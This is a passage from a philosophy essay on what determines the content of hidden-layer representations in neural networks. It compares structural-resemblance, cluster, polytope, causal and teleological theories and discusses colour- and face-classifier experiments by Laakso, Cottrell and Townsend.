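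Cummins's argument is also in some tension with O'Brien and Opie's. O'Brien and Opie want content that shapes processing, and unexploited content by definition does not, at least for now. A structuralist could combine the two arguments by requiring only that a system use some of the relations among its vehicles, and then giving content to the rest of the structure as well. But O'Brien and Opie's argument would then support only part of that content, because it gives no reason to include relations that make no difference to what the system does.

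### Clusters

Rival theorists accept that the layout of activation space matters, but they assign content to regions of it. Shea (2007) argues in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* that neural networks do have representations, once we are explicit about what their vehicles are. His doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), develops the proposal in detail.

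Shea starts from the fact that many trained networks respond correctly to new inputs. The weights explain each response, but they differ from network to network, so they don't show what successful networks have in common. A new chip may also produce an activation pattern that has never occurred before, but the pattern often falls inside a cluster formed by the training chips. The network then treats the new chip as it treated some of the old ones. If it keeps answering correctly, this is presumably because the new chip shares some relevant property with them.

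To find the clusters, one plots the hidden activation points of the training samples that the finished network classifies correctly and groups together points that are close to one another and far from the rest. Shea takes these clusters to be the vehicles. When a cluster is active, it represents that the present sample has a certain property, which must meet two conditions:

- it is common to the samples that activate this cluster and distinguishes them from the samples that activate others;
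- it is relevant, causally or by definition, to whether a sample has the properties that the output units represent.

The outputs need not label the property that a hidden state represents. NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to turn written text into individual speech sounds. Cluster analysis showed that its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants, and on Shea's account some of its hidden states represent that difference. A cluster can also misrepresent. If a new consonant sample activates the vowel cluster, the network has represented it as a vowel.

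The appeal to new samples also keeps Shea from finding content everywhere. He retells an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It did well on the original photographs but failed badly on new ones. The original photographs with tanks were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light. Tanks and morning light separated the two original groups equally well, so only the new photographs showed which property the network was tracking.

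Townsend reports that Shea says in the 2007 paper that a cluster's relation to other clusters does not determine its content, and that two networks can share one cluster even if none of their others match. In the thesis, Shea says that a system's inputs, its outputs, and the circumstances in which it developed help to determine content.

Townsend reports Jon Opie's objection that a network processes one activation pattern at a time, never a whole region of activation space, so it's unclear how a cluster of patterns could have effects. Townsend suggests giving every pattern in the cluster the same content, which seems a fair fix. O'Brien and Opie's theory needs a similar fix, because when only one pattern is present, the network doesn't process its distance from another pattern either.

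### Polytopes

Clusters can have vague edges, and in Townsend's networks neighbouring clusters sometimes run into each other. Feraz Azhar avoids this in *Polytopes as Vehicles of Informational Content in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) by letting the output layer draw the boundaries. A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. In a network with two hidden units and one output unit, the output is

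y = tanh(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b)

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations, and tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a positive output means one class and a negative output the other. With the weights 2 and 3 and a bias of 0.3, which Townsend uses as an example, the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 divides the hidden space in two. The point (0.5, −0.2) gives 0.7 before squeezing and falls on the positive side, while (−0.5, 0.1) gives −0.4 and falls on the negative side.

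The boundary tells us which answer a point leads to, but not yet what the region represents. Azhar settles that by measuring how strongly each region goes with each class of input. For a class x and a region m, the measure is

I(x, m) = P(x, m) × log₂ [P(x, m) / (P(x) × P(m))]

Here P(x, m) is the proportion of all inputs that belong to class x and fall in region m. The fraction compares this proportion with the one expected if class and region were independent. Azhar calls the measure pointwise mutual information, though many authors use that name for the logarithm alone. A region's content is that an input has occurred from the class with the highest value for that region.

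In Azhar's illustration, one of ten inputs lands on the wrong side. Suppose five inputs belong to class A and five to class B, and one of the Bs lands in region 1 with the As. Region 1 then has six inputs and region 2 has four.

| Class and region | Inputs | P(x, m) | P(x) × P(m) | I(x, m) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in region 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| B in region 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.16 |
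| A in region 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B in region 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Region 1 represents that an A has occurred, and region 2 that a B has occurred. The stray B activates region 1, so the network misrepresents it as an A. The four values add up to 0.61 bits, whereas a perfect separation of the two classes would give 1 bit.

A region can represent a class even when most of its inputs belong to another class. Suppose there are two As and eight Bs, and both As and three of the Bs land in region 1. The value there is 0.20 for A and −0.12 for B, so the region represents A even though three of its five inputs are Bs. This result fits how we think of oversensitive alarms, since a smoke alarm is about smoke even if burnt toast sets it off more often than fires do.

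The calculation needs a list of candidate classes. If the red chips, and no others, reflect mostly long wavelengths, then "red" and "reflects mostly long wavelengths" get the same value, and the method can't distinguish them. Shea's requirement that the property be relevant to the output narrows the options more, although it depends on the outputs already having content.

The two theories also have different implications for odd inputs. When Townsend fed random numbers to a colour classifier, the resulting points spread over the whole activation space. If every point leads to some colour name, each of these points lies in a polytope and so, on Azhar's theory, represents a colour, even though the input was noise. On Shea's theory, a point far from every cluster need not represent anything.

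### Causes, functions, roles and surroundings

Shea's and Azhar's theories are specialised versions of older ideas about content. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation*, Stich lists causal, teleological and functional-role theories among a "dizzying range" available.

On a causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it or varies with it in a lawlike way. Azhar's use of mutual information is a related statistical approach. On a teleological theory, a state is about whatever it has the function of indicating, or whatever condition must hold for the behaviour it guides to succeed. Evolution or learning supplies the function, and a state misrepresents when it fails to do what it was selected to do. On a functional-role theory, a state's content depends on how it interacts with inputs, outputs and other states.

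Functional-role theories are the closest to structuralism, because both take relations among a system's states to matter for content. O'Brien and Opie even include causal and inferential relations among those that a resemblance can preserve. But functional-role theories explain a state's content by what leads to it and what it leads to, while structuralism explains content by a match between the relations among states and the relations in some domain. A state can have a rich role in a system even if the system's relations don't match those of any domain.

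Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tie content still less closely to the vehicle. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they apply externalism to AI systems. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its training history and its connections to people and things around it, so two internally identical systems could differ in content. O'Brien and Opie assume that whatever fixes content must make a difference to processing. That premise seems designed to exclude externalism, so it can't be a neutral starting point for deciding between externalism and structural resemblance.

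### The same clusters in a different arrangement

The disagreement shows up in a case where two networks sort the same chips into five hues without error. In each, the red chips form a cluster that leads to the answer "red", and likewise for the other hues. The networks' histories and uses are as similar as possible, but their clusters are arranged differently. The red cluster lies between purple and yellow in network 1, as on the hue circle, but between green and blue in network 2, as in the mismatched pentagon.

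| Theory | Do the contents differ? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong structuralism | Yes | The relations that fix content are different |
| Moderate structuralism that requires exploitation | Not in a plain classifier | The answers do not depend on how the clusters are arranged |
| Cummins's structuralism | Yes | Content depends on structure, whether or not the network uses it |
| Cluster theory | No | The clusters respond to the same properties and lead to the same outputs |
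| Polytope theory | No | The same inputs land in matching regions, so every value is the same |
| Causal theory | No | The same chips cause matching states |
| Teleological theory | No, if training rewarded only correct colour names | The states acquired the same function |
| Functional-role theory | It depends on what counts as part of a role | Matching inputs lead to matching outputs, but other dispositions may differ |
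| Externalism | No | The history and surroundings are the same |

Functional-role theories leave open whether the two networks' states have the same content, because networks with different geometries can make different errors. If noise pushes points out of their clusters, network 1 will tend to mistake red for purple or yellow, and network 2 for green or blue. The contents differ if a state's role includes these tendencies, but are the same if it includes only the normal route from chip to answer.

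Strong structuralists agree that the contents differ, but they still have to say what network 2 represents. Network 2 matches the hue circle perfectly if its clusters are paired with different hues. If the best structural match determines content, then on one such pairing the cluster that green chips activate represents yellow, even though it leads to the answer "green". If the pairing instead depends on which chips activate each cluster, then causes determine which hue each cluster represents, and structure determines only the relations among the hues.

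### Does a theory of content have to explain the geometry?

Townsend's colour networks consistently place similar hues near one another, though nothing in their training specified which hues are similar. He argues that a comprehensive theory of how neural networks operate should explain this, and that the rival theories about separate clusters or polytopes do not. Azhar himself suggests that comparing networks with different numbers of hidden units might require measuring distances between the centres of their polytopes, which is close to comparing prototypes.

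Townsend is right that the regularity needs an explanation, but that doesn't mean a theory of content has to provide one. In many languages, common words tend to be short. Linguists have explained this by the effort speakers save, and no one concludes that a word's length determines its meaning. The consistent geometry of colour networks might likewise come from the spectra, the task and the way training changes the weights. A supporter of Shea or Azhar can accept any such explanation and keep the same account of what each region represents.

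Shea makes a similar point about human concepts. Psychologists find that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others, and many explain this by proposing that concepts have a prototype structure. Shea argues that even where concepts have this structure and it explains the effect, it does not determine what they are about.

Townsend could answer that the networks also represent the relations between hues. A theory that allows a network to represent red and purple, but not that red is more like purple than like green, would then miss part of its content. Whether the networks represent these relations seems to depend on whether anything in them uses the relations. Townsend says that his classifiers do not explicitly use them, so for these networks his answer relies on Cummins's idea of unexploited content. Shea allows for a finer level of description where positions within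 a cluster matter to later processing, and he could presumably say the same about distances between clusters. He would have reason to do so if a network had to judge which of two chips looked more like a third. He could then agree with Townsend that the network's distances represent similarities among hues, and still hold that they do so because training gave them that function.

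## Objections: resemblance is easy to find and leaves content undecided

To determine what internal states represent, structural resemblance must single out one domain from everything the states might resemble, then match each state to one item in that domain. Critics argue that resemblance can do neither without causes or functions. Some also argue that states can have content without resembling anything, or that brains contain no states of the kind structuralists describe.

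### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know the structure of the physical world but very little else about it. He argued that if we knew only its structure, we would know almost nothing about it, because any collection of things has every structure that its size allows. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, traces the worry that structural matches are trivial back at least to Newman's paper.

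Suppose we have five teaspoons, and a family in which Ada is the mother of Ben and Cleo, and Ben is the father of Dan and Eve.

1. Pair each spoon with one member of the family, in any way at all.
2. Define a relation *R* among the spoons. One spoon bears *R* to another whenever the first spoon's partner is a parent of the second spoon's partner.
3. *R* now holds among the spoons exactly where parenthood holds in the family, so the two systems are isomorphic.

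The spoon example depends only on there being five spoons, so it also works with the five prototypes in a colour classifier. If any relation is allowed, the prototypes resemble the family perfectly, and if resemblance were enough for content, they would represent the family.

The obvious repair is to exclude made-up relations such as *R*, which corresponds to no physical fact about the spoons and which nobody would have thought of without the family tree. Marco Facchin's *Neural Representations Unobserved* sets aside "unnatural" ways of dividing up a vehicle because they always yield a structural similarity and a nervous system is unlikely to be sensitive to them. Distance in activation space is a better candidate than *R*, since it limits how much the next layer's responses to two patterns can differ.

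This blocks Newman's construction, but matches are still easy to find if one can choose the pairing. Suppose the first hidden unit has a different level of activity in each of five activation patterns. One can pair the pattern where it is least active to the lightest of five stones, the next to the next lightest, and so on. *More active* then matches *heavier*, and both are ordinary physical relations. The same patterns also match five people ordered by age and five books ordered by price.

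Matching distances is harder than matching an order, because the sizes of the gaps must also agree. But a simple arrangement still has many matches. For example, five evenly spaced seats at a round table have the same relative distances as five evenly spaced hues on the hue circle.

### Which point is red?

Even if something else settles that the domain is hue, a structuralist still has to say which point goes with which hue. Churchland's idea that shapes usually match in only one way can fail to settle this, as some arithmetic shows without a trained network.

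Five hues can be assigned to the corners of a regular pentagon in 120 ways. Ten of these labellings give all the right distances, because the pentagon fits onto itself in ten ways, and each corner is labelled "red" in two of the ten. Someone who knew every distance exactly therefore couldn't tell which corner was red.

Most real domains are less regular than this. In human colour vision, for example, the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so swapping yellow with blue would disturb other relations. Enough irregularities of this kind would in principle leave only one perfect labelling, but in practice they help to identify it only if the match is very precise.

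A second calculation shows how precise the match in distances must be to single out one labelling. Suppose eight grey chips have the lightness values 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The two darkest chips are 0.5 apart, and all other neighbours are 1 apart. Because of this one irregular gap, only one of the 40,320 possible labellings preserves every distance. But if all the labels are reversed, so that the darkest chip counts as the lightest, the 28 distances between pairs of chips still correlate with the true ones at about 0.98.

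If a network matched the domain imperfectly, we might not be able to tell from the match which labelling was right. If its distances correlated with the true ones at 0.90, their correlation with the reversed ones could range from about 0.80 to 0.97, so the wrong labelling might fit better than the right one. Experimenters who compare a network with a colour system, as Townsend does with the Munsell system, avoid this problem by pairing each activation pattern with the colour chip that caused it, so they rely on causation to choose the labelling.

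A structuralist could accept the result. Cummins holds that a representation represents whatever is isomorphic to it, so on his view the pentagon represents the hues under all ten labellings, and the seats at the table too. But then the pentagon's content doesn't help explain why the network classifies this chip as red and not green.

### Resemblance that a system exploits

Most structuralists avoid this result by adding a further condition. Williams notes that they rarely take a structural correspondence to be sufficient for content, and that they broadly agree on what else to require. The system has to exploit the correspondence. He quotes a summary that Lee and Calder gave in 2023, which amounts to this:

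- the system undertakes a task, such as getting to a certain place;
- the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task;
- success depends on how closely the component resembles them.

Drawing on Shea's 2018 account, Williams divides exploitation into two parts and illustrates each with a case where it is missing.

The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the relations among its vehicles. Shea imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that, under some pairing of neurons with things in the person's surroundings, the neurons' relative hues match a relation among those things. It's implausible that the hues represent that relation, partly because no brain process takes a difference in colour between two neurons as input. Newman's relation among the spoons fails for the same reason.

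The match with the domain must also help explain the system's success. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to match the distances among some asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain might well be sensitive to those neural distances, so this match could pass the test that the colours of neurons failed. But the match doesn't help explain the frog's success, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog gets fed.

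Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are a more promising case. Each cell fires most when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite one another. In some models of route planning, the network also runs when the rat isn't moving through those locations, and the pattern of excitation picks out a short route to a goal. If the connections matched the layout of the locations less well, the routes would be worse. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call a similarity that contributes to success in this way a "fuel of success".

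More resemblance is not always better. Facchin points out that an underground map is easier to read when it doesn't show the true distances between stations. Mamak and Miłkowski add in *Meaning from matching* (2025) that copying a target too closely can make a representation too complex for a limited system to use. The condition therefore has to concern resemblance in the respects that matter for the task.

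Correspondences that occur together are harder to deal with. Williams warns that a match with one structure may be a by-product of another match that explains the system's behaviour more directly. In a colour classifier, similar hues might produce nearby points in the hidden layer's activation space only because their reflectance spectra are similar. The network would then match both the hues and the spectra, but its success might depend only on the match with the spectra. Experiments that alter a network's internal structure can show whether its processing uses the distances between such points, but they can't always show which of two closely related domains those distances must match for the network to succeed.

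### Does resemblance or use fix the content?

To apply the success condition, we need to know what counts as success. As Williams explains Shea's view, an outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped in the past to establish or maintain the behaviour that produces it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the behaviour helps the organism survive.

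A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the disposition lasted because those things were usually flies, or food, so catching a flying speck that isn't food is a failure. Training feedback plays a similar role in a neural network, so exploitation brings something like biological function into a structural theory.

This gives some reason to think that use fixes content and resemblance doesn't. Suppose a network uses the distances in a pentagon of activation points to judge which of several chips looks most like a sample. Its success depends on how well those distances match differences in hue. But the match is equally good under all ten labellings, and moving one of the points would worsen it by the same amount under all ten. So we couldn't learn which point represents red even from a perfect test of whether success depends on resemblance. To find that out, we have to look at which chips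 produce which points and what the network does next. Causal and teleological theories already appeal to those facts, and they don't need resemblance to do so.

A moderate structuralist can answer, as with the mismatched pentagon networks, that structure supplies only the content about relations. Place cells make this answer more attractive. What a place cell responds to links it to a particular location, and the strength of the connection between two place cells can then represent how close their locations are. If the connection is too weak, the rat's brain represents the locations as farther apart than they are. A list of what each cell responds to would leave out how the brain represents these distances.

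This reply seems right about relations, but it concedes that individual vehicles get their content from causes and uses, as when a point represents red or a cell represents a corner of the maze. Supporters of teleological theories may reject even the part about relations. They can say that these connections represent relations because they have the function of doing so, as Shea could say of distances between clusters. Resemblance would then make the representation accurate but would not give it its content.

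### Content without a rich structure

Structural resemblance isn't necessary for content either if some states get their content in another way. The usual candidates are detectors, also called indicators. On an indicator theory, a detector represents that the condition it responds to holds.

Facchin reports that neuroscientists routinely take a single neuron's response to represent its target. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to bars at a certain angle, and some cells elsewhere respond to particular quantities or even people. But neuroscientists don't claim that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of the bar and the last spike for the right end.

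According to Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, content can arise when a system exploits either a correlation between its states and the world or a structural correspondence. His definition of a structural representation, which Facchin quotes, starts with vehicles that already represent things. A relation among those vehicles then represents a relation among the things they represent. On this definition, structure adds content to a collection of representations, but the content of the individual representations can come from something else.

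A structuralist can resist by denying that indicators represent anything, as Ramsey does, or by arguing that indicators are themselves structural. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro took the second approach in 2020, arguing that indicators and structural representations differ only in degree. Facchin describes views like theirs as generalising from the mercury thermometer, which structurally resembles what it indicates, to all indicators. Maley reaches a related conclusion in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, where he argues that structural representations are nothing more than analog representations. A liquid thermometer is typically a one-dimensional example.

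Resemblance and correlation also seem to explain behaviour equally well, or equally badly. If someone rearranges a building's corridors without updating a delivery robot's map, the robot makes the same turns as before but ends up in the wrong place. If an experimenter makes a frog's fly-detecting cell fire when there is no fly, the frog sticks out its tongue as before but catches nothing. In both cases the internal state controls the movement, and the movement's success depends on how that state corresponds to the world. So if this is a reason to count the map's resemblance to the building as relevant, it is equally a reason to count the cell's correlation with flies.

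A difference in degree can still be large. An on/off detector matches anything that has two states, and there are only two ways to pair them. A thermometer with eight marks has 40,320 possible pairings with eight temperatures, and only one of them puts the temperatures in the same order as the marks. An activation space with many dimensions can match a domain in many more respects than order. The minimal structure that an on/off detector arguably has fits flies, rain and burglars equally well, so it can't explain why the detector represents flies. Counting indicators as structural representations therefore preserves the claim that every representation has a structural match, but not the claim that the match determines what every representation is about.

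### Getting the target wrong

If a vehicle represents whatever it resembles, it's hard to see how it could ever misrepresent anything. On this view, a set of activation points that doesn't match hue doesn't misrepresent hue, because it either matches something else and represents that correctly, or matches nothing and represents nothing.

Cummins's distinction between content and target answers this. A network can apply a representation to something it doesn't fit, like the tourist using a map of Adelaide in Melbourne. If a network uses the mismatched pentagon to judge how similar hues are, its target is the set of similarities among hues. The pentagon puts red between green and blue, where it doesn't belong, so the network misrepresents hue.

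The answer works, but something other than resemblance has to determine the target. Mamak and Miłkowski similarly distinguish a representation's target, which is the thing the representing process refers to, from its content, which is the conditions that would make it accurate. But when people ask what a map or a brain state is about, they often mean its target. On Cummins's view, how a system uses a representation determines its target, even if structure determines how it represents that target as being.

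A theory that requires a representation to resemble its own target can't account for complete misrepresentation. It can allow a partly inaccurate map of a town, because the map still resembles the town in other respects. But under the theory, a map that gets everything wrong doesn't represent the town at all. Facchin makes a related point about maps that use one mark for several places. A map of Europe can show Paris and Rome as a single point if it shows other cities correctly, but if it did this everywhere, it would no longer be recognisable as a map. Cummins avoids this limit because, on his view, content doesn't depend on resemblance to the target. But his view also implies that a representation's contents include everything isomorphic to the vehicle.

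Mamak and Miłkowski set a stricter standard, requiring that a system be able to detect its own errors, for instance by checking information from one source against another. They suggest that the fly detectors of amphibians may not play any representational role, because the animals don't seem to notice when their tongues bring in dummies instead of insects. A trained colour classifier presumably fails this test too, since nothing in it checks whether a chip it has labelled red is red.

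### Does anything in a brain qualify?

Facchin accepts a strict account of structural representation and argues that nobody has observed anything in the brain that satisfies it. The account comes from Gładziejewski, and it has four conditions:

1. The vehicle is structurally similar to its target.
2. This similarity guides the system's actions towards the target.
3. It can do so even when the target isn't currently affecting the vehicle.
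4. The system can detect errors in the representation.

Facchin reads the first condition as a relation between one vehicle and one target, like that between a street map and a town. He argues that the usual candidates fail to meet it.

A single neuron's response has no obvious parts to pair with the parts of what it responds to. One could divide it into spikes, bursts or changes in voltage, but the choice seems arbitrary.

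Cortical maps look more promising, but their spatial layout may not affect behaviour. The best-known is the sensory homunculus, a strip of cortex where neighbouring areas mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body. A neuron affects behaviour through its inputs and connections, so if one could move the neurons around and keep all their connections, behaviour should stay the same even though the spatial match with the body would disappear. Facchin supports this with an experiment by Hartmann and colleagues (2016), who connected infrared sensors to this region in rats. The arrangement of the sensors respected the layout of the homunculus in only some of the rats. All of the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart with a high success rate, though those with the matching arrangement learned faster. Facchin admits that the experiment is complicated by the fact that it also changed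 which sensors the neurons received signals from.

He also objects that neurons in cortical maps respond to many things. Even place cells respond to smells, touch and the timing of events as well as to places, so they don't pair neatly with locations. In the motor cortex, the number of sites that control more than one limb increases during early development, so if each site is supposed to stand for one part of the body, the match gets worse as control of movement improves.

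Activation spaces matter most for artificial networks. Facchin agrees that the resemblance is real in their case, but he argues that an activation space isn't a vehicle. A group of neurons can produce only one pattern of activity at a time, so the points in the space never exist together. The parts of a physical object must all exist at the same time, so a set of patterns from different moments is an abstraction and can't cause anything. The same objection applies to the hidden layer of a colour classifier.

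A structuralist might reply that resemblance can be partial. Facchin allows for local mismatches, but he thinks those in cortical maps are too widespread to excuse. A structuralist could draw a different reply from Mamak and Miłkowski's framework, although they don't direct it at this argument. They hold that the same vehicle can take part in several correspondences at once. A pattern in the visual cortex might correspond to shapes for one process and to motion for another. A cell that responds to both places and smells would then be part of two structures, and wouldn't count as a failed match with either. This reply needs evidence that later processes separate the two structures, but it removes the assumption that each cell must correspond to only one thing.

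Facchin himself largely provides the best reply for a structuralist about content. He allows that each of many vehicles might get its content from its place in a set that, as a whole, resembles a domain. He calls such vehicles carriers of structural contents, and distinguishes them from structural representations in Gładziejewski's sense. His argument would then not refute structuralism about content, because that theory is about what a pattern represents and doesn't require the whole activation space to be a physical part of the brain.

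The argument does threaten another use of the concept of structural representation. Artiga explains that philosophers have used it to pick out processes that are hard to explain without appealing to representations. If the resemblance belongs only to a set of patterns that never occur together, it's less clear that any part of the brain works like a map.

### Explanations that reach outside the mechanism

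Matej Kohár objects to structural content even where the resemblance is real. Many philosophers think that neuroscience explains an ability by describing a mechanism, a set of organised parts that together produce it. As Mamak and Miłkowski report, Kohár argued in 2023 that such an explanation may appeal only to things within the mechanism's spatial and temporal boundaries. Structural resemblance usually relates something in the brain to something in the environment, so it doesn't meet this condition. The problem is clearest when someone plans a route through a distant city, since the city takes no part in what happens in the planner's head. Kohár concludes that the structure of the internal state can explain success by itself, without mentioning what that state resembles.

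Mamak and Miłkowski reply that resemblance is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. They add that the same neural structure can have different accuracy conditions in different processes, so the structure alone doesn't determine whether the representation is accurate. They also reject the locality requirement. They argue that an explanation of why someone perceives an object correctly has to include the processes that link the object to the brain, and they see no good reason to deny that such an explanation can be mechanistic.

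If two delivery robots work in the same building with different maps, the difference between the maps is enough to explain why one arrives and the other gets lost. But if they have identical maps and work in different buildings, nothing inside them explains why only one succeeds. Success therefore depends on the relation between map and building, as Mamak and Miłkowski hold. Kohár is right about the robots' turns, however, because these depend only on each robot's map, sensors and motors. The resemblance between map and building has no effect on the turns beyond the effects of the map itself.

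That is awkward for O'Brien and Opie, who prefer resemblance to causal history because a vehicle's history isn't present when the network processes it. The relations among vehicles may be present, at least in the way the network's weights respond to them, but the hues or streets they match are outside the system. Resemblance can help explain why processing succeeds, but so can a causal history that connected the right patterns with the right chips, and O'Brien and Opie can't exclude that history merely because it lies outside the vehicle.

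## Experiments that compare networks with one another

Comparing networks shows how much the arrangement of their internal states depends on the task and the inputs, and how much on accidents such as the random starting weights. If structure fixed content but came out differently in every training run, no two networks would represent the same thing. However, two networks can share an arrangement that matches nothing in their domain.

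### Colour networks with different inputs

In 1998, Laakso and Cottrell asked whether creatures with different senses would have similar internal states if they sorted colours in the same way. They imitated different senses by coding the same 627 colour chips in four ways. Three of the codes started from 12 of the 61 readings in each chip's spectrum:

- The real code used the 12 readings themselves, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
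- The binary code turned each reading into an eight-digit binary number, which gave 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian code gave each reading five input units, each tuned to a different level of light.
- The sequential code ignored the spectrum and used the three digits of the chip's place in the list, so that chip 245 became (0.2, 0.4, 0.5).

For each code, five networks with three hidden units, each with different starting weights, were trained to sort the chips into five colours. The distance correlation between hidden layers was always above 0.87 for networks with the same code. It was above 0.8 between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between those networks and the sequential ones.

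The agreement among the first three codes is less surprising because the inputs were already alike. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the codes to differ, but the distances between chips in the real and Gaussian codes correlated at nearly 1, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. The sequential code is a better test because it was almost uncorrelated with the others. It also distorts the order of the list. For example, chip 245 is as far from chip 345 as from chip 244, because in each case one digit changes by one. But the code still carries information about colour, because the list was grouped by colour, starting with 115 reds and then 120 yellows.

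Their second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Some networks used all 61 readings, and others used a version of the sequential code. The networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. The table gives average distance correlations for the rest.

| Comparison | Spectra | List positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers with different numbers of units (3 to 10) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
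| Hidden layers of ten networks with 5 units each | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Hidden layer and its own input (3 to 10 units) | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The last row shows that training had rearranged the chips, so copying a shared input does not fully explain the similarity between the hidden layers. However, the correlation between networks that received spectra and those that received list positions was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right. In the earlier pentagon example, tight clusters produced a correlation of 0.55 even when the hues were in opposite orders, so 0.3 suggests that some of these networks had not yet formed tight clusters. Whatever the cause, only the first experiment provides evidence that networks with very different inputs converge.

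Townsend later repeated both experiments and got similar results. In his own series, networks with only two hidden units did learn the five colours, so the earlier failures must have been due to the training method.

### Churchland's formula

Churchland's own formula for comparing prototypes also uses the distances between them. If AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network, and A′B′ is the distance between the corresponding prototypes in another, then

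similarity = 1 − mean( |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′) )

where the mean covers every pair of prototypes. Two identical shapes score 1. If the second shape is a copy twice the size, each A′B′ equals 2AB, so every term is AB / 3AB, or one third, and the similarity is 0.67. The distance correlation between the same two shapes is 1. As Townsend reports, Churchland also suggested rescaling one network's distances so that both sets have the same total length, and with this correction the copy scores 1.

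A second problem, which rescaling doesn't solve, is that very different shapes also get high scores. The pentagon in hue order and the mismatched pentagon have the same total length but a distance correlation of −1. Each pair of distances is 1 and 1.62, in one order or the other, so every term is 0.62 / 2.62 and Churchland's formula gives 0.76. Townsend found the same problem with two arrangements of four points. In one, point A was closest to D and furthest from B, and in the other it was closest to B and furthest from D. Their distance correlation was −0.48, but the formula gave 0.69. He concluded that distance correlation was the better measure and used it for his main results.

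### Faces

Townsend suspected that a high correlation over all activation points might hide disagreement about the categories. He trained networks to identify people from photographs. One set of photographs had 8 of each of 10 people, and the other had 11 of each of 15 people. For each set, he trained 20 networks with 80 hidden units and 105 networks with between 5 and 25 hidden units. He then measured agreement over all photographs, over prototypes (one for each person), and over the photographs of a single person.

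| What he compared | 80 units, 10 people | 80 units, 15 people | 5–25 units, 10 people | 5–25 units, 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototypes | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Photographs of one person | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks correctly identified about 98 per cent of new photographs in the first set and 95 per cent in the second. Their patterns of closeness between internal states were fairly similar across all photographs, but there was hardly any similarity in which people's photographs were represented close together.

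A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that all photographs of one person produce exactly the same point. Let *p* be the share of pairs of photographs that show the same person, and *r* the correlation between the two networks' prototype distances. Let *c* be the standard deviation of the prototype distances divided by their mean, and suppose it is the same in both networks. The correlation over all photographs is then

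(p + c²r) / (p + c²)

With ten people and eight photographs of each, 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person, so *p* is about 0.089. If *c* is 0.14 and *r* is 0.07, the formula gives 0.83, the value Townsend measured. For the second set, *p* is about 0.061, and a *c* of 0.15 gives 0.75, close to the measured 0.74. So we would expect his results if the small networks placed all the people at roughly equal distances from one another and varied only slightly, in unrelated ways.

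Churchland's formula supports this reading. Townsend applied it to the same small networks and got scores of 0.94 and 0.93 for the prototypes. He took these scores to show that the formula misses real differences in structure. But two unrelated lists of distances that each vary by about 14 per cent around the same mean would score about 0.92, so the formula's results are compatible with the distance correlation. Each network probably places any two people about equally far apart, and the small differences that remain don't match between networks.

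Ten points that are all equally far apart would be little help to a structuralist, because all 3,628,800 ways of assigning ten names to them preserve the distances.

The larger networks do share a more detailed arrangement. Townsend concludes that a hidden layer has to be big enough before a consistent arrangement develops. His comparison doesn't fully isolate size, because the 80-unit networks all had the same design while the smaller ones came in 21 sizes, and he averaged over all pairs. Mixed sizes can't be the whole explanation, though, since his colour networks also varied in size and still had closely matching arrangements. It is also unclear what the larger networks' shared arrangement reflects. When he looked at which people one of these networks placed closest together, he couldn't tell whether human viewers would find them alike.

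Training method may matter too. A face network that Garrison Cottrell helped to build, and that Churchland discussed, separated male from female faces in its hidden layer. Townsend's networks did not necessarily do so, and he attributes the difference to the output units for gender in Cottrell's network. But he also reports that the hidden layer of Cottrell's network first learned to reproduce the photographs, and that training on names and gender then set only the connections from the hidden layer to the outputs. If so, the gender labels can't have shaped the hidden layer, so the separation must have come from the photographs.

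### The same chips, different tasks

To find out how much the task matters, Townsend trained three groups of networks on the spectra of the same 627 chips. One group learned to sort the chips by hue, a second by lightness and a third by saturation, which is how vivid a colour is. He also trained another three groups on a larger set of 1,269 chips, with 421 readings for each chip and ten hues instead of five.

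| Networks compared | 627 chips | 1,269 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Both sort by hue | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Both sort by lightness | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both sort by saturation | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Hue and lightness | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Hue and saturation | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Lightness and saturation | 0.33 | 0.37 |

These figures are averages over all activation points. They are good evidence that the arrangement depends on the task, because networks with the same inputs agree much less when they learn different distinctions. So the inputs alone can't explain why networks trained on the same task agree.

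The 0.57 between hue and saturation is harder to explain. Two chips of the same hue may have very different saturation, so grouping by one shouldn't produce grouping by the other. A hue network may also separate greyish chips somewhat from vivid ones, because greyish chips are hard to sort by hue.

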